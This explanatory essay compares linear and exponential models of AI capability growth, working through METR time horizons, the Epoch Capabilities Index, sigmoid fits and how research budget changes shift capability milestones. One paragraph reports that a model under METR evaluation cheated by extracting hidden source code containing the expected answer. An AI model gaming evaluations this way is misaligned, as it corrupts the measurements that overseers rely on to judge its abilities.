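# Linear and exponential models of AI capability growth, and whether progress is proportional to resources

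## Capability, resources and the two equations

Two equations recur in discussions of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) advances. In one, the capability of an organisation's best AI system rises by the same amount every year, and in the other it rises by the same percentage. People who use either equation usually also assume that an organisation that puts in twice the money, computing power and staff will advance twice as fast. They can then estimate how a larger or smaller research budget would change the pace of progress.

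Suppose a laboratory moves 10 percent of its research budget from building more capable models to making its existing ones safer. A 10 percent loss in progress could mean several things. If the lab's system would have gone from 100 to 120 on some scale over the year, losing 10 percent of its capability leaves it at 108, while losing 10 percent of the year's improvement leaves it at 118. The loss can also be measured in time, since the lab will still reach 120, only later. The level gap is the shortfall in capability at a given date. The time lag is the delay in reaching a milestone, which is a fixed level of capability.

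AI companies made such moves in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and six to twelve months generally separate American models from Chinese ones. He was measuring the lost progress in time, but Anthropic chose the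 six-week delay, and nobody has offered it as an estimate of how much progress was lost by transferring staff.

A 10 percent move would be large by the standards of current safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publicly report how they allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) relays the company's own estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. If Anthropic moved a tenth of the other 94 percent to safety, the safety share would rise to about 15 percent.

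### Solving the equations

C stands for capability, measured on any chosen scale, and t for time in years. dC/dt is the rate at which C changes, in points per year. If dC/dt stays at 20 for six months, C rises by 10 points.

The linear law is dC/dt = k. The pace is k whether the system is weak or strong, so after t years the gains add up to kt, and a lab that started at C₀ has reached

C = C₀ + kt.

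The exponential law is dC/dt = kC. Here the pace is proportional to the capability already reached, so a system at 200 improves twice as many points per year as a system at 100. To solve the equation, divide both sides by C. The left side becomes (1/C)(dC/dt), which is the rate of change of ln C, the natural logarithm of C. That rate is constant and equal to k, so ln C = ln C₀ + kt, and undoing the logarithm gives

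C = C₀·e^(kt),

where e is about 2.718. The philosopher Toby Ord solves the same equation in a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors: Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it to an animal population in which k is the birth rate minus the death rate. Capability doubles when e^(kt) = 2, which takes ln 2/k years, or about 0.693/k. The starting level drops out, so going from 100 to 200 takes as long as going from 200 to 400.

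The constant k is a number of points per year in the linear law and a proportional rate in the exponential law. In the table, both laws start at a capability of 100 with an initial pace of 20 points a year, so k = 20 for the linear law and k = 0.2 for the exponential.

| Year | Linear: capability | Linear: pace (points per year) | Exponential: capability | Exponential: pace (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
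| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 122 | 24 |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 149 | 30 |
| 3 | 160 | 20 | 182 | 36 |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 223 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 272 | 54 |

After one year the two labs are almost level. The exponential lab gains 22 points rather than 20 because improvements made early in the year speed up progress for the rest of it. By the fifth year the exponential lab is 72 points ahead.

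The same solutions give the time needed to reach a milestone. Each small step in capability takes a time equal to its size divided by the pace of growth at that point, and Ord adds up these times. Reaching a milestone M takes (M − C₀)/k years under the linear law and ln(M/C₀)/k years under the exponential. With the numbers in the table, the linear lab needs five years to get from 100 to 200 and another five to reach 300. The exponential lab needs about three and a half years for the first hundred points and about two for the next.

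Ord treats both laws as members of a family in which the pace of progress is proportional to capability raised to some power r. Setting r to 0 gives the linear law, 1 gives the exponential law, and one half gives an intermediate law in which capability grows with the square of time. Either law can be useful without holding indefinitely. Ord points out that many processes that look exponential turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Which law fits also depends partly on the scale chosen for C, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly.

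### What k leaves out

Neither equation mentions a budget. The resources are inside k, and to ask what a cut does one has to take them out. Write R for the resources a lab puts into research per year, and assume that k = aR, where a measures how much progress each unit of resources buys. The laws become

linear: dC/dt = aR

exponential: dC/dt = aRC.

If the lab in the table spends $100 million a year, a is 0.2 points per million dollars under the linear law and 0.002 per million under the exponential. Under the resource-proportional assumption, doubling R doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

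Both solutions hold even when the budget changes from year to year. If S is the lab's total spending since the starting date, then C = C₀ + aS under the linear law and C = C₀·e^(aS) under the exponential law. Each additional million dollars adds a fixed number of points in the linear case and multiplies capability by a fixed factor in the exponential case. Under either law, a budget cut slows growth but doesn't reduce the capability already reached.

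R combines several resources into one number. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, names compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research. Compute is computing power, which comes from specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Money matters mostly because it buys compute and researcher time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, treats compute as a frontier lab's main input and stresses that any compute the lab uses for safety is unavailable for serving customers or advancing the frontier.

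Research compute is further divided into training compute, which produces the finished model, and experiment compute, which is used to test ideas for better models, mostly at a smaller scale and often without success. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses this division in a simulation of future progress. It attributes half of recent progress to more compute and half to better software, and it models software improvement as depending on two inputs, the mental work of designing new methods and the compute to test them. Experiment compute is scarce in practice. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said executives refused some requests from outside the language-model teams and granted others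 too little compute to validate the research. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed that the company was turning away from long-term research, which he said still takes the majority of its compute. A 10 percent cut in the budget could fall on training runs, experiments or salaries, but k = aR combines all three in a single R.

The idea behind effective compute is that better software and more compute are partly interchangeable. If a new method lets a lab reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, a lab that adopts it without reducing its compute can do what would previously have taken ten times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gives the usual definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra converted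 efficiency gains into equivalent compute in her 2020 report on how much compute human-level AI would need, to put hardware and algorithms on one scale.

The efficiency term is large and uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of that may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Multiplying by this term is also only an approximation, because some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16.

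Because a frontier lab's compute is growing quickly, cutting its research compute differs from freezing it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab whose stock of compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety amounts to twice as many chips half a year later. If a lab growing at that speed moved 10 percent of its research compute elsewhere, its research compute would return to the old absolute amount in about four weeks but would still be 10 percent below where it would otherwise have been. A cut is therefore a reduction relative to what the lab would have used at each date, while a freeze keeps the budget at today's amount.

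### Three meanings of "proportional to resources"

People say that AI progress is proportional to resources and mean at least three different things by it.

Under the resource-proportional assumption, the pace of progress is proportional to the resources in use now. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a version in which the pace equals research productivity multiplied by research compute raised to a power called the elasticity. An elasticity of 1 makes the pace strictly proportional to research compute, and a lower elasticity means diminishing returns. Productivity in that model rises with capability because better AI systems speed up research, so two labs with equally good systems differ in pace only if their research compute differs.

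Another claim is that a lab's level of capability is proportional to the total it has ever spent: C = bS, where b is a constant and S is now counted from the beginning of the lab's history. Under the linear law, this is nearly the same as the resource-proportional assumption, since each dollar adds the same number of points whenever the lab spends it. The two differ under the exponential law, because a dollar spent late, on top of a strong system, adds more points than a dollar spent early.

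Growth-rate proportionality means that the growth rate of capability is a constant times the growth rate of resources. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this relationship for METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiment compute. It then adds the observation that the horizon and research compute each grew at a constant percentage rate from 2019 to 2025. Together, these imply that halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. If the model also includes researchers, and their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

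These claims are hard to tell apart while budgets grow at a steady rate. Suppose a lab has doubled its budget every year for a long time and spent $800 million in the latest year. It spent $400 million the year before, $200 million the year before that, and so on, for a total of about $1.6 billion. That total has also doubled every year. Capability would therefore have doubled every year whether it is proportional to total spending or grows at the same rate as the annual budget.

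The table assumes that the budget is frozen at $800 million and that capability is 100 on the day of the freeze. For the resource-proportional assumption, it uses a value of *a* that gives a gain of 50 points in the first year.

| What follows resources | At the freeze | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace follows current resources, linear law | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
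| Pace follows current resources, exponential law | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| Level follows total spending | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Growth rate follows growth of resources | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the pace of progress follows current resources, a lab that freezes its budget still gains 50 points a year under the linear law and 50 percent a year under the exponential. If the level of capability follows total spending, the lab also gains 50 points a year, because each year adds another $800 million to the total, but its annual percentage gain falls from 50 to 33 to 25. If the growth rate of capability follows the growth rate of resources, capability stops rising, because the budget is no longer growing.

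That last row overstates how abruptly progress would end. Whitfill and colleagues say their rule holds once growth has settled after a change, which they estimate takes months while compute grows at its recent pace. In the equations behind the rule, a lab with a fixed amount of compute can no longer make its training runs bigger, but it keeps running experiments and finding better algorithms. Its percentage gain shrinks each year but takes a long time to dwindle to nothing.

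## Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

The examples so far have given capability in points without saying what a point is, and that choice decides which of the two equations holds. Suppose C obeys the exponential law, and score the same systems a second time by L = ln C. As in the solution of that law, ln C rises at the constant rate k:

dL/dt = k.

If a capability score grows exponentially, its natural logarithm, L, grows linearly. The exponential lab's scores in the first table went from 100 to 122, 149 and 182, while their logarithms went from 4.61 to 4.81, 5.01 and 5.21, rising by 0.20 each time. Conversely, if a score rises by a fixed amount each year, e raised to the power of that score rises by a fixed percentage each year.

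Whether the linear or the exponential equation fits AI capability depends on how capability is scored. This is rarely a problem with money, because two dollars buy twice as much as one. Tests can show that one AI system is better than another, but there is no agreed test of whether it is twice as capable.

### What survives a change of scale

Switching from C to ln C doesn't change the date of a milestone, because "C reaches 200" and "ln C reaches 5.30" describe the same event. Time lags also stay the same, but gaps in capability level change. Suppose two labs follow the exponential path in that table, one a year behind the other. In year five the leader is at 272 and the follower at 223, so the follower's score is 18 percent lower. On the logarithmic scale the scores are 5.61 and 5.41, so the follower is still one year behind, but its score is less than 4 percent lower.

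The resource-proportional assumption also survives. Write the pace as dC/dt = aR·g(C), where g(C) is 1 under the linear law and C under the exponential. Let D = f(C) be any other smooth scale that ranks systems in the same order. By the chain rule,

dD/dt = f′(C)·dC/dt = aR·f′(C)·g(C).

The new scale changes how the pace of progress depends on capability, but not how it depends on resources, R. If two labs have equally good systems and one has twice the resources, that lab still progresses twice as fast. If the elasticity of pace with respect to R is something other than 1, the new scale doesn't change that elasticity either.

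Comparisons between different levels of capability are less robust. The exponential lab's pace rises from 20 to 45 points a year over four years but stays constant on the logarithmic scale, so whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale. How far along a lab is also depends on the scale. A lab that starts at 100 and doubles its score every year takes four years to reach 1,600. After two years it is at 400, which is a fifth of the distance in points and half of it in doublings. Someone who extrapolated from the points gained so far would expect the rest to take eight years, but it takes two.

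Real figures show the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks needing four to eight hours. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the rate doubled on the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer ones. Because a success rate cannot pass 100 percent, its graph has to flatten eventually even if the agents keep improving at the same speed.

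### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known series behind the claim that AI progress is exponential. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the model's probability of completing a task that takes a human time t is

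p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s),

where s sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. The 50 percent time horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h. The model itself usually finishes much faster than the human.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of successive leading models. The table's last column gives the same figures as doublings since GPT-3.5, a logarithmic scale. The final row comes from a newer METR task suite, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

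| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Doublings since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | about 12 |

Nearly all the progress happened in the last year when measured in hours, but it is much more even when measured in doublings. Doublings have still become faster, taking about six months each between GPT-4 and o1 and three to four months since.

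Published doubling times vary in the same way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the horizon as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 109 days with its original tasks and 89 days for the same models with the enlarged suite it introduced in January, Time Horizon 1.1. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

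The latest data points are the least certain, because a test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its 12-hour estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

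In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a suite with much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the result, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Recent estimates of the doubling time fall between three and four months for this kind of task,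 and a different selection of tasks would probably give a different range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A simple average wouldn't work, because some benchmarks are harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a standard solution, which it uses for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the ECI. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

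p = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

METR's formula can be written as p = σ(s(ln h − ln t)), which has nearly the same form as Epoch AI's. The logarithm of the horizon, ln h, takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the human time, ln t, takes the place of difficulty. The match isn't exact, because METR fits s separately for each model while Epoch AI fits a separately for each question. Still, the similarity is a reason to expect an index of this type to behave like the logarithm of a time horizon.

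The data roughly agree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. That is 20 points in a little under 14 months, or about 17 a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every three and a half months, in line with METR's recent figures. This estimate is rough because the trend uses only two models and the rule comes from the models METR happened to test. But Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of METR's horizon and leaves the ECI as it is when comparing the two.

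So the ECI can rise by a steady number of points a year while the time horizon doubles at steady intervals, and both can reflect the same progress. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary. Epoch AI could have scored the two models that set the scale at 0 and 20, and only the labels would change. A lab whose ECI score is 10 percent lower therefore doesn't necessarily have 10 percent less capability. It is more useful to say that a lab 15 points below 150 is about a year behind at the recent pace of progress.

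In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that equal multiples of human task time are not always equal steps in difficulty for an AI. He estimated difficulty directly from which of 26 models solved which of 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' time horizons crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1. If the horizon had doubled at regular intervals throughout, progress measured by Fithian's difficulty estimates would have sped up once models left that range.

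### Has the time horizon started to level off?

The disagreement so far could be settled by taking logarithms. A sharper dispute is about whether growth in the horizon has begun to slow, and here the two sides predict different things. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's data. Its standard form is

h(t) = H/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

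Well before the date t₀, the sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth at rate r. At t₀, the inflection point, the horizon has reached half its ceiling H and is gaining hours at its fastest rate. After that, the gains shrink. Ge and colleagues placed the inflection on 6 June 2025. They report that METR's own study also tried sigmoids and found inflection points far in the future.

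The same data can support both answers partly because the two groups penalise errors differently. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The sigmoid with the June 2025 inflection minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. A prediction that misses GPT-5's three-hour horizon by 20 percent is then off by 36 minutes, while one that doubles GPT-4's four-minute horizon is off by four minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts 81 times as much, so a handful of recent models determines most of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two curves' errors directly is unfair because the methods differ.

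METR objects to fitting sigmoids because the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings. It also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. In its original paper, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

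Later horizons suggest that the simple sigmoid is wrong. A standard sigmoid with an inflection in June 2025 can never rise above twice its value on that date. The leading horizon was then between o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's three hours, so the ceiling would be below about six hours unless the curve ran well above the data. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours eight months later, but that is weak evidence on its own because its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is much harder to reconcile with a six-hour ceiling, even allowing for the change of tasks.

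Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two components, the base abilities a model gets from its initial training and the reasoning abilities that companies have added since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Each component follows its own sigmoid. In their fit, the base component passed its inflection point just after that release, reasoning has driven most of the gains since, and reasoning will reach its own inflection point soon.

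Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about multiplying k such components, each a sigmoid, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before any of them bends, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single sigmoid. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls by the rate of one sigmoid, and after the last one the product is flat. On this account, exponential growth lasts as long as people keep finding new components, so it depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, a question the researchers leave to others. They also concede that they haven't validated the assumption that the components multiply, that their model has more parameters than METR's, and that they assessed it only on the data they had fitted it to.

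Ge and colleagues' forecast and METR's are nearly the same until about July 2026, so the data have only just begun to distinguish them. The November results favour METR's forecast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A few months of data can't rule out a slowdown in 2027, but a plateau in the near future now looks less likely than when Ge and colleagues wrote.

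### Tests for acceleration

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for the opposite change, an acceleration, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning coding problems. It tried eight curves on each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI also tested how well each curve predicted later data, to guard against curves that only fit the past. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

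On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that steepen. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

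WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them for such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

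A straight line in the ECI or in the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to exponential growth in hours. Two straight lines, the later one steeper, correspond to exponential growth that switched to a faster rate around 2024. Growth whose rate keeps rising is different and would need a continuing cause, such as AI systems speeding up the research. There is some sign of a further change at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as two years of historical progress in one. This description requires counting a point gained by a strong model as equal to a point gained by a weak one, which is a choice of scale that the data cannot establish.

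Epoch AI and Ge et al. both find that reasoning models changed the trend in late 2024. Epoch AI's best fit extends the reasoning-model trend in a straight line, while in Ge et al.'s sigmoid model it eventually levels off.

### Linear progress from exponential spending

Some observers reject the word "exponential" for a reason that has little to do with curve fitting. Many benchmark scores, plotted against the logarithm of the resources used, rise in a roughly straight line until they near their maximum. Call the score B and write

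B = b·ln R + c,

where b and c are constants. If resources grow exponentially at rate g, then ln R rises by g every year and B rises by bg. Exponential spending buys linear progress.

On this view, AI progress has strongly diminishing returns to resources, but it doesn't stop. If a benchmark score rises 10 points each time resources triple, and resources triple every year, the score rises 10 points a year. Once spending can't grow that fast, the same money still buys more computing power as chips get cheaper. If tripling then takes three years, the score rises a little over 3 points a year and each improvement takes three times as long, which people who expected exponential progress might call a plateau.

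The equation is equivalent to proportional growth rates on a different scale. Exponentiating both sides shows that e^B is proportional to R^b, so the percentage growth of e^B is b times the percentage growth of resources. Whitfill and colleagues' rule for the time horizon has the same form. Someone who calls AI progress linear because benchmark scores rise linearly could therefore agree on the facts about every model and every budget with someone who calls it exponential because the time horizon doubles. Whether growing compute explains the trend has to be checked against the record of spending.

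The logarithm fits the resource-proportional assumption only if it applies to total spending. Suppose B = b·ln S + c, where S is everything the lab has spent so far. Since S grows by R each year,

dB/dt = bR/S.

At a given capability, S is fixed, so doubling the budget doubles the pace of progress. The lab that doubled its budget every year had spent $1.6 billion in total when it froze the budget at $800 million a year. Before the freeze, B rose by b·ln 2 a year. In the first year after the freeze, total spending rose by half, and B rose by 58 percent of its earlier annual gain. B rose by 42 percent of that gain in the second year and 32 percent in the third. If B depended on the current budget instead, it would have stopped rising as soon as the lab froze its budget.

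The case for calling progress exponential is strongest when the measure is economic value. An employer who pays a programmer by the hour pays four times as much for a twelve-hour task as for a three-hour one. If AI systems take on longer tasks, the price of the largest job they can do rises in proportion to the time horizon, not to its logarithm. Equal steps on the ECI would then bring ever larger increases in value. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October, up 62 percent in a month. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute.

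Use and value can also grow exponentially for reasons unrelated to capability. Most successful technologies spread that way at first, even if the product hardly improves. A longer horizon on METR's tasks does not carry over directly to paid work. Naam calculates, from the companies' own data and with his own adjustments, that AI systems reach 80 percent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He finds that OpenAI's figure is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on actual tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Work that falls just short of a usable standard may be worth very little, so a steady rise in capability could produce almost no value for years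 and then a great deal within months.

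## What a larger or smaller budget does under each equation

If the resource-proportional assumption is true, a budget change shifts milestones by the same amount of time whether progress follows the linear law, the exponential law or something in between. Its effect on the level of capability still depends on the law.

### Each milestone has a fixed price

One equation covers both laws:

dC/dt = aR(t)·f(C).

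The budget R(t) can now change over time. The factor f(C) is 1 under the linear law and C under the exponential law. Other choices of f describe research that gets harder or easier as capability rises.

To solve the equation, separate the variables by moving everything that involves C to one side and everything that involves time to the other:

dC/f(C) = aR(t) dt.

Now add up each side from the starting date to the date T when the lab reaches a milestone M. On the right, the budget adds up to total spending, S(T). On the left, the sum runs over all the capability levels between C₀ and M:

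∫ dC/f(C), taken from C₀ to M, = aS(T).

The left side depends on the milestone and f, not on the budget or time, so a lab reaches the milestone when its total spending reaches a fixed sum. For the lab that started at 100 and spent $100 million a year, getting to 200 costs $500 million under the linear law and $347 million under the exponential. The lab reaches 200 once it has spent that amount, whether that takes two years or ten.

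*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same rule under the name "research clock". The clock measures accumulated research capacity instead of months, and each capability level corresponds to one reading.

The effect of a budget change depends only on the spending plans, not on the function f. If a lab would have reached some level in three years, it now reaches that level once it has spent what the old plan would have spent in three years. The date when the lab reaches 200 may differ between the linear and exponential equations, but a given cut delays whatever the lab would have achieved in three years by the same amount under both. This is true even if research gets harder as capability rises, because that difficulty is part of f. It would not be true if the budget itself had diminishing returns.

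### A 10 percent cut to a flat budget

If a lab with a flat budget permanently cuts it by a tenth, after five years it will have spent what it would otherwise have spent in four and a half. Its capabilities will therefore be where they would have been six months earlier. The delay is the same under both equations, but the resulting gap in capability level differs.

| After five years | Full budget | 10 percent less | Shortfall |
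|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles yearly | 32 times the start | 22.6 times the start | 29 percent of capability |
| Capability gains 15 points yearly | 75 points gained | 67.5 points gained | 10 percent of the gain |

In the doubling case, the cut leaves 4.5 doublings instead of five, so capability grows by a factor of 22.6 instead of 32. The shortfall widens from 7 percent after one year to 29 percent after five and 50 percent after ten. In the linear case, the lab always makes 90 percent of the gain it would have made without the cut. If it started at 100, it ends at 167.5 instead of 175, which is only 4 percent lower.

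The delay is longer for later milestones. The lab on the full budget reaches 22.6 after four and a half years, and the lab on the reduced budget reaches it after five, six months later. The reduced-budget lab reaches 32 after 5 ÷ 0.9 = 5.56 years, almost seven months late. With a flat budget, a permanent 10 percent cut delays every milestone by a ninth of the time it would have taken, so the lag grows without limit.

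A budget increase works the same way, although an increase and a cut of the same percentage don't have equal effects. With 10 percent more money, the doubling lab ends at 45 times its starting level and the linear lab gains 82.5 points. The milestone due in five years arrives five and a half months early, which is a little less than the delay from an equal cut. The wait for a milestone is inversely proportional to the budget, so doubling the budget halves the wait.

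If the lab halves its budget for the first year only, it loses half a year's spending. Every later milestone is six months late, and the delay stays constant while the budget stays flat. The lab permanently remains 7.5 points behind under the linear law and 29 percent behind under the exponential law.

### When the budget is growing

The budgets of leading AI companies have grown sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It estimates that the part spent on training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the total bill for the second quarter was 300 percent higher than a year earlier,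 or four times as large. A lab whose research budget triples yearly is therefore a cautious example compared with Anthropic's past year, though no company can keep up such growth indefinitely.

Suppose a lab starts out spending at a rate of $100 million a year, and the rate triples every year. It spends $182 million in the first year, $546 million in the second and $1,638 million in the third, or $2,366 million altogether. A milestone that costs $2,366 million would therefore take the lab three years to reach.

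A permanent 10 percent cut leaves the lab $237 million short on the due date. By then the lab is spending at a rate of $2,430 million a year, even after the cut, and its budget is still rising, so it makes up the difference in about 34 days. With a flat budget, making up a tenth of the total takes four months.

Halving the budget for only the first year delays the milestone even less. The lab forgoes $91 million, which is under 4 percent of the milestone's cost, and three years in it can make that up with about 12 more days of spending. With a flat budget, the same cut would delay the milestone by six months, because the first year accounts for a third of the three-year total.

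For a permanent cut, let g be the growth rate of the budget and c the fraction removed, so that c is 0.1 here. If the original due date is T, the new date T′ satisfies

(1 − c)(e^(gT′) − 1) = e^(gT) − 1.

When the milestone is far off, the 1s hardly matter and the delay approaches

T′ − T ≈ ln(1/(1 − c))/g.

A 10 percent budget cut delays a milestone by at most the time the reduced budget takes to grow back to the amount before the cut. If the budget triples each year, that limit is 35 days, however distant the milestone, and the cut is almost the same as following the original spending plan 35 days late. If the budget grew fivefold a year, the limit would be 24 days.

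The table compares several changes for a milestone due in three years. Each column starts from a plan that reaches the milestone on time.

| Change to the plan | Flat budget | Budget tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less from now on | 4 months late | 34 days late |
| 10 percent more from now on | 3.3 months early | 30 days early |
| Half the planned spending in year one | 6 months late | 12 days late |
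| Half the planned spending in year three | 6 months late | 3.1 months late |
| Budget held at its starting rate for a year, with growth beginning after that | no change | 11.5 months late |

A cut to a flat budget causes the same delay whichever year the lab makes it, but when the budget is growing, halving the third year's spending delays the milestone almost eight times as long as halving the first year's. In the last row, the lab stays at its starting budget for a year and postpones all budget growth by that year. It reaches the milestone nearly a year late, because the later, much larger budgets pay for most of the work, and they all arrive twelve months late.

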